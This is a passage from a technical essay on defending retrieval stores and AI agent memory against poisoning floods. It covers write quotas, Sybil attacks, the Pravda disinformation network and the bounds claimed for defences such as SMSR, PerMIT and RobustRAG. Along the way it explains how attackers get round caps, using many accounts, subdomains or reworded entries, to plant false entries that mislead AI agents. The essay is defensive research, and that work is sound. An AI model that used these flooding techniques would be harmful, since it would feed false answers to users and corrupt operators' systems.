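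*Agent Memory Guard*, a software package from the same organisation, OWASP, comes closer to a limit meant to protect integrity. It checks each read and write to an agent's memory, and its detectors look for unusually large entries and unusually fast changes. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports that it caught 37 of 40 attack samples overall and 80% of the oversized entries. The package's description doesn't mention a quota for each writer, so a slow flood might not trigger the detector for fast changes.

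Research on agent memory has also concentrated on controls that don't count a writer's entries. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a review of proposed defences, describes three types that act before an entry is stored: scanning its content, checking its origin and scoring how unusual it looks.

Sharma names per-user write quotas as a control against poisoning, because the paper's probability bound holds only if the attacker has few entries. The justification is that most production platforms limit how many interactions a user can submit per session or per day. But these rate limits on conversations don't cap the total entries a user accumulates over months, which keeps growing if the memory never deletes any. Sharma also doesn't test a quota.

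A brief search of research preprints in December 2026 found no study that tests a write quota or a read-time cap against rank flooding. The estimates for caps of one, three or five entries therefore come from attacks of different sizes, not from systems that enforced a cap. They don't account for how an attacker would adapt to the limit or how many honest uploads the store would refuse.

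## Attackers with many accounts or many sites

A quota on each writer limits an attacker only if the attacker has few identities. If the attacker has *a* accounts and each may store Q entries, the total is

a × Q

With a cap of two, five accounts can add ten entries at once, enough to fill a top-10. Rate limits have the same weakness. Under the limit in the earlier example, one account needed four days to add ten entries, but five accounts can add two each on the first day. Pathak and Sharma point out that an attacker can also upload ten documents gradually from different accounts, which defeats both rate limits and checks for sudden bursts.

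This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. How well a quota withstands one depends on what another identity costs.

### What a flood costs

Suppose the attacker needs n entries near one question and each account costs p. The attack then costs

(n / Q, rounded up) × p

Here are the costs of a ten-entry flood, with invented prices:

| Cap per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $0.10 per account | Price per account that makes the flood cost $50 |
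|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $1.00 | $5 |
| 2 | 5 | $0.50 | $10 |
| 5 | 2 | $0.20 | $25 |
| 24 | 1 | $0.10 | $50 |

Lowering the cap from two to one doubles the attacker's cost, and so does doubling the price of an account. But a higher price discourages honest people who want to add a single page, while a lower cap obstructs those with long documents. Even under a cap of two, an honest writer would need twelve accounts to store the 24-entry file from the earlier example.

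If accounts are almost free, even a cap of one entry per account adds little to the cost of an attack. An attack that works with a single entry, such as CorruptRAG, needs only one account, whatever the cap.

An attacker with many targets needs fewer accounts to get round a read-time cap than a standing cap. Flooding 100 questions with ten entries each takes 500 accounts under a standing cap of two, because each account can store only two entries. A read-time cap of two applies to each question separately and doesn't limit what an account stores, so five accounts could flood all 100 questions.

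### Why one party can pass for many

Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002), argued that one party can almost always present several identities if no central authority vouches for them. The paper is about peer-to-peer networks, in which computers share work without a central server. An honest computer has to decide which of the identities it meets belong to different parties. It can rely on a trusted agency or, in the case Douceur examined, where there is no such agency, on its own tests or on identities it has already accepted.

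A test can distinguish two parties from one only if it requires something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time allowed for one. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest participant can therefore pass as ten participants. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of identities.

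Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs q existing members to vouch for it, q colluding members can admit unlimited false identities. Even one weak attacker can gain several identities if honest members test newcomers at different times. With 100 honest members and q = 5, the attacker can gain 20 identities by presenting a different one to each group of five.

Douceur concluded that a network without an authority is safe only if all participants have nearly equal resources, everyone tests all identities at the same time, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of bad participants. He considered these conditions unrealistic in a large network.

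The argument assumes that participants start as strangers and learn about each other only through messages. A retrieval store usually has an operator, who can act as the missing authority by checking employment records or identity documents. But an operator who asks only for an email address relies on email providers, which may give one person many addresses. Douceur calls this kind of reliance implicit certification and warns that an apparently unrelated change can undermine it.

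*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate these attacks. It adds that the certifying authority must ensure each party has exactly one identity, and that Douceur gives no method for doing so.

### Staff accounts, free accounts and domains

In a company store, the employer can give each employee one account. A dishonest employee then has one write quota, unless colleagues help or the employee steals their passwords. Automatic imports are a weak point, because a program that copies in customers' support tickets may appear in the store as a single writer. The operator would have to count each customer as a separate writer.

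On a public service with free sign-up, an attacker may need only time to create extra accounts. A per-account quota can contain accidents and careless attackers, but a determined attacker can raise their total allowance by creating more accounts.

Web pages often have no account attached, so the closest substitute for a writer is the domain, such as example.com. It is a poor substitute because one owner can register several domains and add free subdomains, such as news.example.com, and because a wiki or blogging site puts thousands of unrelated writers under one domain.

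Pathak and Sharma prove that upload filters cannot stop coordinated poisoning. Their proof does not apply to checks on the source's identity, but they note that open stores typically lack the identity systems these checks require.

### Charging for accounts or delaying them

A sign-up fee makes flooding more expensive, but how much depends on whether the attacker pays once or repeatedly. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, studied this for open systems such as blockchains. They define C(s, T) as the least an attacker must spend to have the influence of s participants for T periods.

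The cost C(s, T) grows more slowly than s × T if the attacker can divide a resource among identities, add up the influence it buys, reuse it later and transfer it between identities. Computer hardware and invested money can both be used this way, so the attacker buys enough once and keeps the influence without paying again in each period. For the cost to grow at least in proportion to s × T, each participant needs a separate resource that nobody can transfer or save for the next period.

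If a retrieval store charges a one-off fee of $1 per account, five accounts cost an attacker $5, however long the attacker keeps them. If the fee is $1 a month, they cost $60 over a year. A refundable deposit is weaker than either fee, because the attacker can recover the money and use it to open more accounts.

However, a document store differs from a blockchain in that a planted document can keep affecting answers after its writer stops using the account. A monthly fee makes a flood more expensive to maintain only if the store hides or deletes an account's entries when the payments stop.

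Delays have a similar limitation. If new accounts must wait 30 days before adding anything, five accounts can wait at the same time, so the flood takes no longer to prepare than a single entry. The attacker can also buy accounts that have already waited. A rule that a verified human must take part in each period would be harder to avoid. Maleki and colleagues list this as a possible way to place a lasting burden on attackers, but only if people can't sell or share their credentials or have software take part for them.

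### Caps on whole organisations

An operator can also cap the total number of entries stored by all the accounts in an organisation. With a group cap of G, the organisation can store at most the smaller of aQ and G entries. If Q = 2 and G = 4, a hundred accounts can store no more than four entries in total.

A group cap requires the operator to know which accounts belong together, and it makes honest colleagues share an allowance. The hydrologist in the earlier example would need 720 entries before anyone else in the department added a paper. An attacker with one account could also use up the group's allowance, so each account needs its own cap as well.

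A group cap at read time avoids most of these storage problems. The department could store everything, but only two of its passages could appear in the results for any question.

Accounts on a public service may not belong to an organisation. The operator could group them by payment card or internet address, but attackers can vary these, and honest people in the same office may share an address. The operator could also treat all unverified accounts as one group and limit them to, say, two of the ten places, so that even a thousand fake accounts could hold only two. But honest newcomers would compete for the same two places, and an attacker whose entries were closest to the question would take both.

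### Requiring independent sources to agree

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) proposes a rule under which an attacker gains nothing from extra untrusted identities. When an agent saves a memory, the system labels it by the channel it came through, such as the user, a trusted tool or an outside web page. Anything the agent derives from untrusted material, including its own summaries, stays untrusted.

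An untrusted memory can determine a consequential action, such as whom to pay, only if two independent trusted principals confirm the detail or the user authorises that exact action. A principal here is a source the operator recognises as an authority. In Louck's example, a company's internal registry and a confirmation from its bank would count as two principals, but two copies of the same web page would not.

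Louck used a program to check all 3,270 reachable states of a small model of the system with three memory slots and at most two sessions. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result towards larger systems. In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded against the rule. Attacks that disguised where a memory came from succeeded up to 68% of the time against existing defences.

This protection covers actions but not ordinary answers. Louck leaves biased answers out of scope but would show users where the untrusted material came from. If an attacker floods the shop's store with pages promising 90-day returns, the rule could stop an agent from paying a refund on day 80, but the chatbot could still tell customers they have 90 days.

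### One endorsement per identity: PerMIT

*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared memory for agents that counts how many identities endorse an entry. A user must confirm a new entry before using it, at a gate that displays the exact text. A language model can make this decision for the user. Each identity can endorse an entry at most once. After ten endorsements for use with a particular tool, an entry becomes "community-confirmed", and other users can use it with that tool without checking it themselves.

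If somebody rejects an entry, the system pauses its promotion and opens a review. The review panel is the next 31 eligible people who try to use the entry. The system restores the entry after twenty acceptances or removes it after twelve rejections, so the review can end before all 31 have voted.

A poisoned entry can therefore become community-confirmed either without a dispute or after surviving one. Let N be the endorsement threshold and f the number of identities the attacker ever controls. On the undisputed route, at least N − f honest reviewers must miss the poison. If each catches it with probability q, the chance that they all miss it is at most

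(1 − q)^(N − f)

In their main example, Jiang and colleagues set N = 10, f = 2 and q = 0.6. All eight honest reviewers must make a mistake, which has a probability of 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel route adds about 0.83%. This assumes the attacker holds at most one panel seat, so at least 19 of the other 30 panellists would have to accept the entry. Together, the two routes give an upper limit of 0.896% per promotion attempt.

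The limit depends heavily on f. Keeping the other values the same, the formula for the undisputed route gives:

| Identities the attacker controls | Honest reviewers who must be fooled | Upper limit on success |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0.07% |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 2 | 16% |
| 10 | 0 | 100% |

An attacker with ten identities can supply every endorsement. PerMIT's guarantee therefore depends on an identity system that keeps the number of identities an attacker controls well below the endorsement threshold.

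An attacker who made 100 independent attempts, each with a 0.896% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. PerMIT limits how often an owner can submit entries and how often the same text can re-enter the process. A reworded entry counts as new text, so only the limit on the owner would restrain an attacker who keeps rewording entries.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems for PerMIT about a single user's memory and checked them with the proof software Lean. The first guarantees that every value reaching a sensitive tool is something the user typed or approved for that tool. The second guarantees that hidden, unapproved content can influence the agent only through what the gate displays. They also proved the community limit, but did not check that proof in Lean. The proofs do not show that real reviewers catch 60% of poisoned entries.

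The researchers then simulated five billion promotion attempts, using reviewer error rates they chose themselves. None of the nine attack strategies exceeded the proved limit. In one setting, raising the threshold from 3 endorsements to 14 cut the limit by a factor of 58 and required only 0.64 more approvals per user. Higher thresholds eventually stop helping because they don't affect the panel route. Risk rises when reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

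Finally, they tested communities of up to 90 agents on customer-service tasks for a telecoms company. They submitted 12 malicious entries, and none became community-confirmed. With only 12 attempts, a true success rate of up to about 26% is still consistent with that result. Each community also used a single model family to write and review entries, although the simulations support using varied reviewers. The researchers leave attacks that adapt to live reviewers for future work.

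### When a trusted writer is compromised

Identity checks don't stop a malicious employee or an attacker with a stolen password. A quota still limits how much either can add, but that protection is weak if trusted writers have allowances as large as the hydrologist's.

Louck says that requiring two principals limits the damage from one compromised channel. But in the published procedure, the system checks for two principals only when a detail comes from untrusted memory. The output of a compromised trusted tool would carry a trusted label, so the agent could act on it without a second source. Louck names a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk. In PerMIT, a stolen account counts towards f, so the guarantee weakens with each account the attacker steals.

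A trusted source can also spread false material unintentionally. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia and chatbot answers cited pages from a propaganda network. If a retriever returns a Wikipedia article that cites the network, a per-domain cap counts that result against Wikipedia, not the network.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of automated websites that repost and translate material from Russian state media, social media and Telegram channels. It has no connection to the Russian news outlets of the same name. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) investigated the network with the Finnish company CheckFirst. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) traces it to an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

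The American Sunlight Project (2025), a US group that studies disinformation, counted 182 domains and subdomains associated with the network. It concluded that the network appeared to be set up to flood language models with pro-Kremlin content. DW, the German broadcaster, cites the group's estimate that 97 of these sites publish more than 10,000 articles a day, or about 100 per site.

#### How much it affects chatbots

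NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, published the best-known evidence of an effect. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. According to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database, the testers asked each chatbot about 15 false claims in three ways (innocent, leading and malicious), for 450 answers in total. The chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no response 18% of the time.

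Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed that account in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. They criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for including in its count some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. They repeatedly put 13 prompts to four chatbots and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported disinformation, and 8% linked to Pravda sites, mostly to warn about or question the claims.

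Almost all those links appeared in answers to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories and had little mainstream coverage. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which reliable sources are scarce, more than deliberate manipulation. But both explanations can be true, because a flood is most likely to succeed where few good pages compete with it.

Later studies also disagree. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers and repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of them. The questions were about topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

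In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) asked five models 6,000 questions, some based on Kremlin propaganda and others on news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions about the propaganda, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narratives, and the share was lower for general questions.

*LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. Most of those citations were to openly Russian state media and institutions, and only 1% were to the Pravda network. The sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids can't explain the whole problem.

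#### What a per-domain cap could have limited

A standing cap of two articles for each of the 182 domains and subdomains would allow 364 entries. That is far fewer than the 3.6 million articles that Sadeghi and Blachez attribute to the network in 2024, but still more than enough to fill a top-10.

Counting subdomains together would make the cap much stricter. In autumn 2024 the network began redirecting its sites to a single domain, news-pravda.com, and by early 2025 it was using 140 subdomains. A cap of two entries per subdomain would allow 280 entries, while the same cap on the parent domain would allow two. The network could get around the stricter cap by going back to using many separate domains, as it did before.

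An operator could try to group separate domains by owner. DFRLab found 21 sites aimed at Ukrainian cities on one internet address, and an advertising code that linked 14 news sites to the Crimean company. The operator can use these clues to apply one cap to each group, but unrelated sites may share an address, and an owner who knows about the cap can use different addresses and codes.

A cap at read time could have affected only answers that drew on the network's pages. UNITED24 Media reports that NewsGuard found 56 of the 450 answers linked directly to Pravda stories, citing 92 different articles. A cap of two per domain would have removed third and later links from the same domain, but one retrieved article can be enough to mislead a model. The cap would also have done little about state media, which can be cited without running many sites.

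Blocking the domains an operator has identified would remove even the first article. But neither blocking nor a cap at retrieval can remove what a model learned in training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive used for training, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Developers may filter these pages out before training. DFRLab could not test whether models had memorised them, because the model it used predates most of the network's articles. A per-domain cap could reduce the number of these pages in a training set, but the developer would have to apply it before training.

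## From a cap on writes to a bound on wrong answers

A quota limits how many entries an attacker can add, but an operator wants to limit wrong answers. Sharma's defence for agent memory, SMSR (Signed Memory with Smoothed Retrieval), connects the two. It answers each question several times from random samples of the retrieved entries, then takes a vote. If only a few of the retrieved entries are poisoned, most samples miss them, and a short calculation puts an upper limit on the attacker's chance of winning the vote. The calculation is useful only if a quota or another control keeps the number of poisoned entries small.

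### How SMSR answers a question

The first part of SMSR is the signed writes described earlier, which keep out intruders who write straight to the database. A server uses a secret key to create the tags, and an intruder without the key has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of guessing a valid tag. In Sharma's tests, intruders' entries succeeded 93% to 100% of the time with no defence and never with the tag check on.

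Sharma recommends changing the signing key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates every memory signed with the old key. An operator who wanted to keep those memories would have to sign them again, including any that are poisoned.

Since a malicious user's entries also get valid tags, SMSR adds a second part:

1. The system retrieves the m signed entries closest to the question. This is the candidate pool, and m is larger than k.
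2. It draws k entries from the pool at random, and the model answers from those alone. It does this n times, with a fresh draw each time.
3. A second model, the judge, labels each answer as correct, malicious or neither.
4. The system finds the most common label and returns the first answer that has it.

Sharma used m = 20, k = 5 and n = 5. Every candidate has the same 5 in 20 chance of entering a sample, whether it ranked first or twentieth. An attacker can get an entry into the pool by making it very close to the question, but once it is in the pool, extra closeness gives no advantage.

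### Why the vote counts verdicts

Suppose a customer asks the shop's chatbot how long they have to return a laptop, and two of the five samples contain a planted page. The model answers "90 days" from both. The other three samples contain nothing useful, so it answers "I don't know", "The documents don't give a return period" and "I couldn't find that". All three count as the verdict "neither", which wins by three to two. If the system counted exact wording instead, "90 days" would win with two votes, because the other answers would get one each.

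Sharma calls this the Consistent Minority Effect. An attacker's claim is specific, so it comes out in the same words each time, while the wording of honest answers varies. Sharma applied both ways of counting to the same five answers for each of 15 questions. Voting on wording returned the attacker's answer to 14 questions, and voting on verdicts returned it to two. When Sharma repeated the vote on verdicts 30 times, the rate settled at 37.8%, so the first result was lucky. Sharma did not repeat the vote on wording.

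It isn't clear how the judge would work outside the tests. Each test question came with a known correct answer and a known false one, but the published algorithm gives the judge only the question and the model's answer. Those alone are not enough to check whether a company's expense limit is $50,000. If the operator had a reliable source for the limit, the agent could answer from that source and skip the vote. A more practical judge might group answers that mean the same thing, without deciding which group is true. The bound derived below would still apply if a group needed more than half the runs to win.

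### Deriving the bound

There are C(m, k) ways to choose k entries from a pool of m. If t of the candidates are poisoned, C(m − t, k) of those choices contain no poison. The probability that a run is clean is therefore

p = C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

With m = 20, k = 5 and t = 1, this is 11,628 / 15,504, or 0.75. The remaining 0.25 is the 5 in 20 chance of drawing the one poisoned entry.

The bound assumes the worst about contaminated runs, that a single poisoned entry in a sample always produces the attacker's answer. It also assumes that a clean run never does. The attacker then wins a majority only if at least half the runs are contaminated. Since the draws are independent, the chance of this is a binomial sum:

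bound = sum, for i from n/2 (rounded up) to n, of C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i)

With five runs and t = 1, the sum has three terms:

- three contaminated runs: 10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² = 0.0879
- four contaminated runs: 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 = 0.0146
- five contaminated runs: 0.25⁵ = 0.0010

The total is 10.4%. With two poisoned candidates, p falls to 0.553 and the bound rises to 40.2%. With three, p is 0.399 and the bound is 68.4%.

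The bound applies to each query. If a hundred customers ask about laptop returns and one of the twenty candidates is poisoned, up to about ten customers on average could be told 90 days.

### What the tests found

Sharma invented a company and wrote 15 questions about its policies, such as how long it keeps personal data. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, was both the agent and the judge. In a store with 20 honest memories and one poisoned entry, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials, which is below the 10.4% bound. Sharma calls this store "production-scale", though the stores in other poisoning studies hold thousands or millions of entries. The attack succeeded at the same rate with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sharma takes this as evidence that the defence works across model families, but both are Anthropic's Claude models.

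A smaller store held ten honest memories, so the pool contained everything in the store, including the poison.

| Poisoned entries | Pool | Bound | Success with identical copies | Success with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 41.5% | 37.8% | 43.1% |
| 2 | 12 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 3 | 13 | 94.5% | 92.7% | 96.2% |

With three poisoned entries, sampling gave almost no protection. The measured rates were also very close to the bounds, so the worst-case assumption was nearly true here, and one poisoned entry in a sample was usually enough to decide that run.

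In the more realistic test described earlier, where the agent wrote and signed the poison itself, SMSR cut the attack's success rate from 65.3% to 5.3% on the store with 20 honest memories. The starting rate was lower partly because three of the 15 false claims were implausible, and the agent resisted them without any defence.

Accuracy on clean questions fell from 90% to 85%. Sharma ran 80 clean trials across four set-ups. If they were evenly split, each set-up had 20 trials, and the drop could be a single question. Each question also needs ten model calls instead of one, five to answer and five to judge. Sharma estimates the cost at about a tenth of a cent per question and says that running the calls in parallel would keep the delay to about twice the usual.

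#### The most common verdict may not have a majority

All three success rates for paraphrases are slightly above their bounds. Sharma attributes this to sampling noise, which could explain each excess. But the algorithm also differs from the theorem, which assumes that the attacker needs a majority. The algorithm instead returns the most common of three labels.

Five runs could be labelled "malicious" twice, "neither" twice and "correct" once. The attacker then ties for first place with only two contaminated runs. If every such tie went to the attacker, the worst case for t = 1 and m = 20 would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%, the chance of two or more contaminated runs.

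Sharma suggests raising n to seven, which should tighten the bound to 7.1%. With seven runs, however, three malicious labels win if the other four split into two correct and two neither, and the chance of at least three contaminated runs is 24.4%. The measured 8.0% suggests that such splits were rare in practice, but a guarantee has to cover them. To rule out these wins, the system should return an answer only if more than half the runs give its label, and otherwise decline to answer.

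#### The correct answer has to survive the sampling too

Random sampling is as likely to leave out a lone honest entry as a lone poisoned one. If only one of the 20 candidates contains the returns policy, each run has a 25% chance of including it, and at least three of the five runs include it only 10.4% of the time. The system would usually return "I don't know", even with no attack. Five of the 20 candidates would have to contain the policy for it to appear in at least three runs about 95% of the time.

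Sharma measured the 85% accuracy on the ten-memory store, where a lone entry would reach a majority of runs half the time. Most of those questions must therefore have had several useful entries, or have been answerable some other way. Sharma doesn't report accuracy for the 20-memory store, or how often the answers were correct during an attack, so some of the attacks that SMSR defeated may have ended in a refusal rather than a correct answer.

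The attack success rate doesn't measure losses like these, which can be large. In an experiment in *Utility Under Attack* (2026), poison making up 1.2% of the store cut accuracy on a long-term memory test from 85% to 30%.

Sharma also recommends rejecting near-duplicates when the agent writes them, to keep t small. That would also remove some honest repetition, which SMSR needs to keep the right answer in the vote.

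### How many candidates a quota requires

For k = 5 and n = 5, Sharma's rule of thumb for keeping the bound at or below 10% is m = 19t. Sharma gives exact minimums of 21, 39 and 57 candidates for one, two and three poisoned entries. The rows below for five and ten poisoned entries apply the rule and the same formula.

| Poisoned candidates | Bound with 20 candidates | Larger pool | Bound with the larger pool |
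|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 21 | 9.1% |
| 2 | 40.2% | 39 | 9.6% |
| 3 | 68.4% | 57 | 9.8% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 95 | 9.5% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 190 | 9.2% |

The rule works because the bound depends mostly on the poisoned share of the pool, which has to stay near 5%. If there is one attacker with one account, a quota of ten entries per writer therefore requires a pool of about 190 candidates.

The row for t = 5 contradicts Sharma's statement that for t of 5 or more, the bound stays near 1 whatever the value of m. The bound is near 1 at m = 20 but not at m = 95, and for any fixed t it falls towards zero as m grows. Sharma then recommends more runs or a higher ratio of m to k, and with k fixed at 5, raising that ratio means raising m.

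A large pool creates a different problem by diluting the right answer. With 95 candidates, a lone honest entry has about a 5% chance of being in each run. About 26 of the 95 would have to contain the answer for it to reach most runs as reliably as it does when five of 20 candidates contain it. Few questions about a shop's returns policy have 26 entries that answer them. The store also needs enough honest entries to fill the pool, and entries become less relevant further down the ranking.

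### Checking content instead of counting entries

Sharma offers a theorem to show that a defence needs some record of where entries came from. According to the theorem, any deterministic filter that uses only an entry's text and the question lets some poisoned entry through.

The theorem is false as stated, because it doesn't require the filter to accept anything, and a useless filter that rejects everything lets no poison through. Requiring the filter to accept some honest entries wouldn't fix this, because it could accept only texts on a fixed list. The proof covers only filters that accept any fluent text close enough to the question. An attacker can get past these by writing a fluent, relevant text that is false. This narrower result is still useful, and it is supported by Sharma's tests, in which entries written to look like ordinary company policy got past a filter for keywords and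 unusual text every time.

The sampling bound needs only a limit on t. It doesn't use signatures, and Sharma acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover them. Signatures still help enforce the limit, because an intruder's entries don't count toward a quota.

#### A-MemGuard

Another way to check content is to compare the retrieved memories with one another. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the model reason from each retrieved memory separately, reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of linked ideas, and discards any memory whose chain differs too much from the rest. In the paper's example, a memory says to prioritise urgent-looking emails. This seems sensible until a phishing email arrives, when that memory leads the agent to favour the attacker's message and the other memories don't. The system also saves the faulty reasoning as a "lesson" and checks later plans against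 it, so that one mistake doesn't lead to more.

Wei and colleagues report that this cuts attack success by more than 95%. They assume that only a small fraction of the memory is malicious. A flood can break this assumption for a single question even if the store as a whole is almost all clean. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* that a check of this kind fails once the poisoned entries become the consensus.

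Sharma compared SMSR with an "A-MemGuard-style" defence in the store with 20 honest memories. The attack succeeded 3.8% of the time against that defence and 8.0% of the time against SMSR. Sharma calls the results comparable because their 95% confidence intervals overlap (2.4% to 6.0% and 5.8% to 10.9%), but two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the rates is statistically significant. A standard test comparing 17 and 36 successes, out of 450 trials each, gives a p-value of about 0.007. That test treats the trials as independent, whereas Sharma repeated the same 15 questions 30 times, so the evidence that the A-MemGuard-style defence did better is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests, though it still favours that defence over a tie.

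However, Sharma tested a much simpler defence than A-MemGuard. This defence generates one answer with the retrieved memories and one without, and uses the one without if they disagree. An invented company's policies aren't in a model's training data, so the answer without memories will rarely be right. The defence could reach 3.8% by refusing most questions, and Sharma doesn't report its accuracy on clean ones. The comparison is therefore little evidence about either A-MemGuard or the value of a formal bound.

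### Guarantees that need poisoned passages to be few

Two earlier defences come with proofs for document collections. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages. A poisoned passage can then affect only one answer, and the system limits how much any one answer counts when it combines them.

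For multiple-choice questions, the combination is a plain vote. If the leading answer is more than k′ votes ahead among the honest passages, k′ poisoned passages cannot overturn it, whatever they contain. Free text needs another method, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and writes a final reply from the common ones. With ten usable answers and the default settings for short questions, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so a word invented by a single poisoned passage is dropped.

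The defence by Xiang and colleagues guarantees a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer ones against any attack that poisons one passage out of ten. SMSR's bound does not guarantee correctness, since a system that refused every question would satisfy it. With the defence in place, the attacks that Xiang and colleagues tried, including PoisonedRAG, succeeded at most 15% of the time, compared with 37% to 100% without it.

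The guarantee disappears when five of the ten passages are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues argue that no method working only from the retrieved text can do better, because even a person can't find the right answer unless useful honest passages outnumber poisoned ones. Irrelevant honest passages don't help, so if only one of the ten passages gives the returns policy, a single planted page removes the guarantee.

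*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) looks for contradictions instead of counting votes. The model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers. The system then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other, and gives only that set to the first model. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.

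If contradiction detection is perfect and the honest documents all agree, this method removes every poisoned document whenever fewer than half the documents are poisoned. The honest documents form one consistent set, and any consistent set that includes a poisoned document must leave out all the honest ones, so it is smaller. For a detector that makes some mistakes, the proof requires a large number of documents, with at most a fifth of them poisoned. Simulations with realistic error rates suggest that the method tolerates about 3 poisoned documents out of 10, or 7 out of 20.

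In a test with GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions, a hidden instruction in the top-ranked document cut ordinary RAG's accuracy from 66.6% to 31.2%. With ReliabilityRAG, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 59.6%. When the instruction was in the tenth document instead, accuracy was 65.4%.

For larger sets, Shen and colleagues also draw random samples, and their bound resembles Sharma's. In their example, poisoned documents carry 10% of the sampling weight and each sample has two documents, so 81% of samples (0.9²) are clean. With 20 samples, the chance that at least half contain poison is at most 2.1%. This bound comes from a general inequality that is easy to apply but loose, and the exact binomial sum gives about 0.2%.

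The important difference is that this method samples higher-ranked documents more often. That makes sense for web search, where Shen and colleagues assume that years of anti-spam work have made the top places hard for an attacker to reach. A plain embedding store has no such protection, and a flood like Pathak and Sharma's takes the top places first.

The weights in Shen and colleagues' experiments show how much this matters. They retrieve 50 documents and give each one 90% of the weight of the document above it, so the first has about 10% of the total. By their formula, one planted document in first place gives a failure bound of about 2%. Planted documents in the top two places raise it to 38%, and in the top three to 97%. If they fill the top four places, the guarantee no longer applies, even though they make up only 8% of the documents. Accuracy held up fairly well in tests with up to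 40% of the documents poisoned, but those were the lowest-ranked ones.

*PRA-RAG* (2026), a newer defence with a proof, samples groups of three from eight retrieved texts. Its standard test poisons 20% of the eight, rounded down to one text.

Sharma argues that the guarantees of RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG don't carry over to agent memory, because nobody knows in advance how many of the retrieved entries an attacker wrote. But SMSR has the same gap, since its bound also depends on a number that the operator has to assume. The earlier proofs concern the set of passages that reaches the model, so they don't depend on when the poisoned passages were added. All of these defences need a separate mechanism to limit the number of poisoned entries.

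### Applying a read-time cap to the candidate pool

A standing cap limits t only indirectly, because an attacker can't have more entries in the pool than in the store. A read-time cap can limit t directly if the system applies it while building the pool.

The argument below is derived from Sharma's formula, but Sharma did not test it. Suppose the system goes down the ranking, accepts at most c entries from each writer, and stops when it has m candidates. An attacker with one account then has at most c poisoned candidates, however many entries that account has stored. Each additional poisoned candidate raises the bound, so the worst case is t = c, and the chance of a wrong majority is at most the bound for c poisoned candidates among m.

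| Limit on one account | Most poisoned candidates | Pool needed for a bound of about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Standing cap of 10 | 10 | About 190 |
| Standing cap of 24 (one 10,000-token file) | 24 | About 456 |
| Standing cap of 720 (the hydrologist's papers) | 720 | About 13,680 |
| Read-time cap of 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Read-time cap of 2 | 2 | 39 |

The hydrologist could therefore keep all 720 entries without weakening the bound. An attacker gets c candidates per account, so five accounts under a cap of two could place ten poisoned entries in the pool, and the operator would again need about 190 candidates.

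A standing cap still helps keep the search short. With a standing cap of 24 and a read-time cap of two, examining 61 entries is enough to fill a pool of 39, provided no other writer exceeds the read-time cap.

The harder requirement is having enough writers. A pool of 39 entries, with at most two from each writer, needs at least 20 writers who have entries close to the question. If only five do, including the attacker, the pool has at most ten entries, two of which may be poisoned, and the bound is then 92%.

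RobustRAG assumes a limit on how many of the retrieved passages an attacker controls, and the same cap would provide one. With k = 10 and a read-time cap of one, an attacker with one account can hold only one of the ten places, the case Xiang and colleagues mainly tested. This doesn't require a larger pool, so it avoids diluting the right answer. However, at least two other passages must give that answer, and the cap means they must come from different writers.

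## Detecting or delaying a flood at upload and at query time

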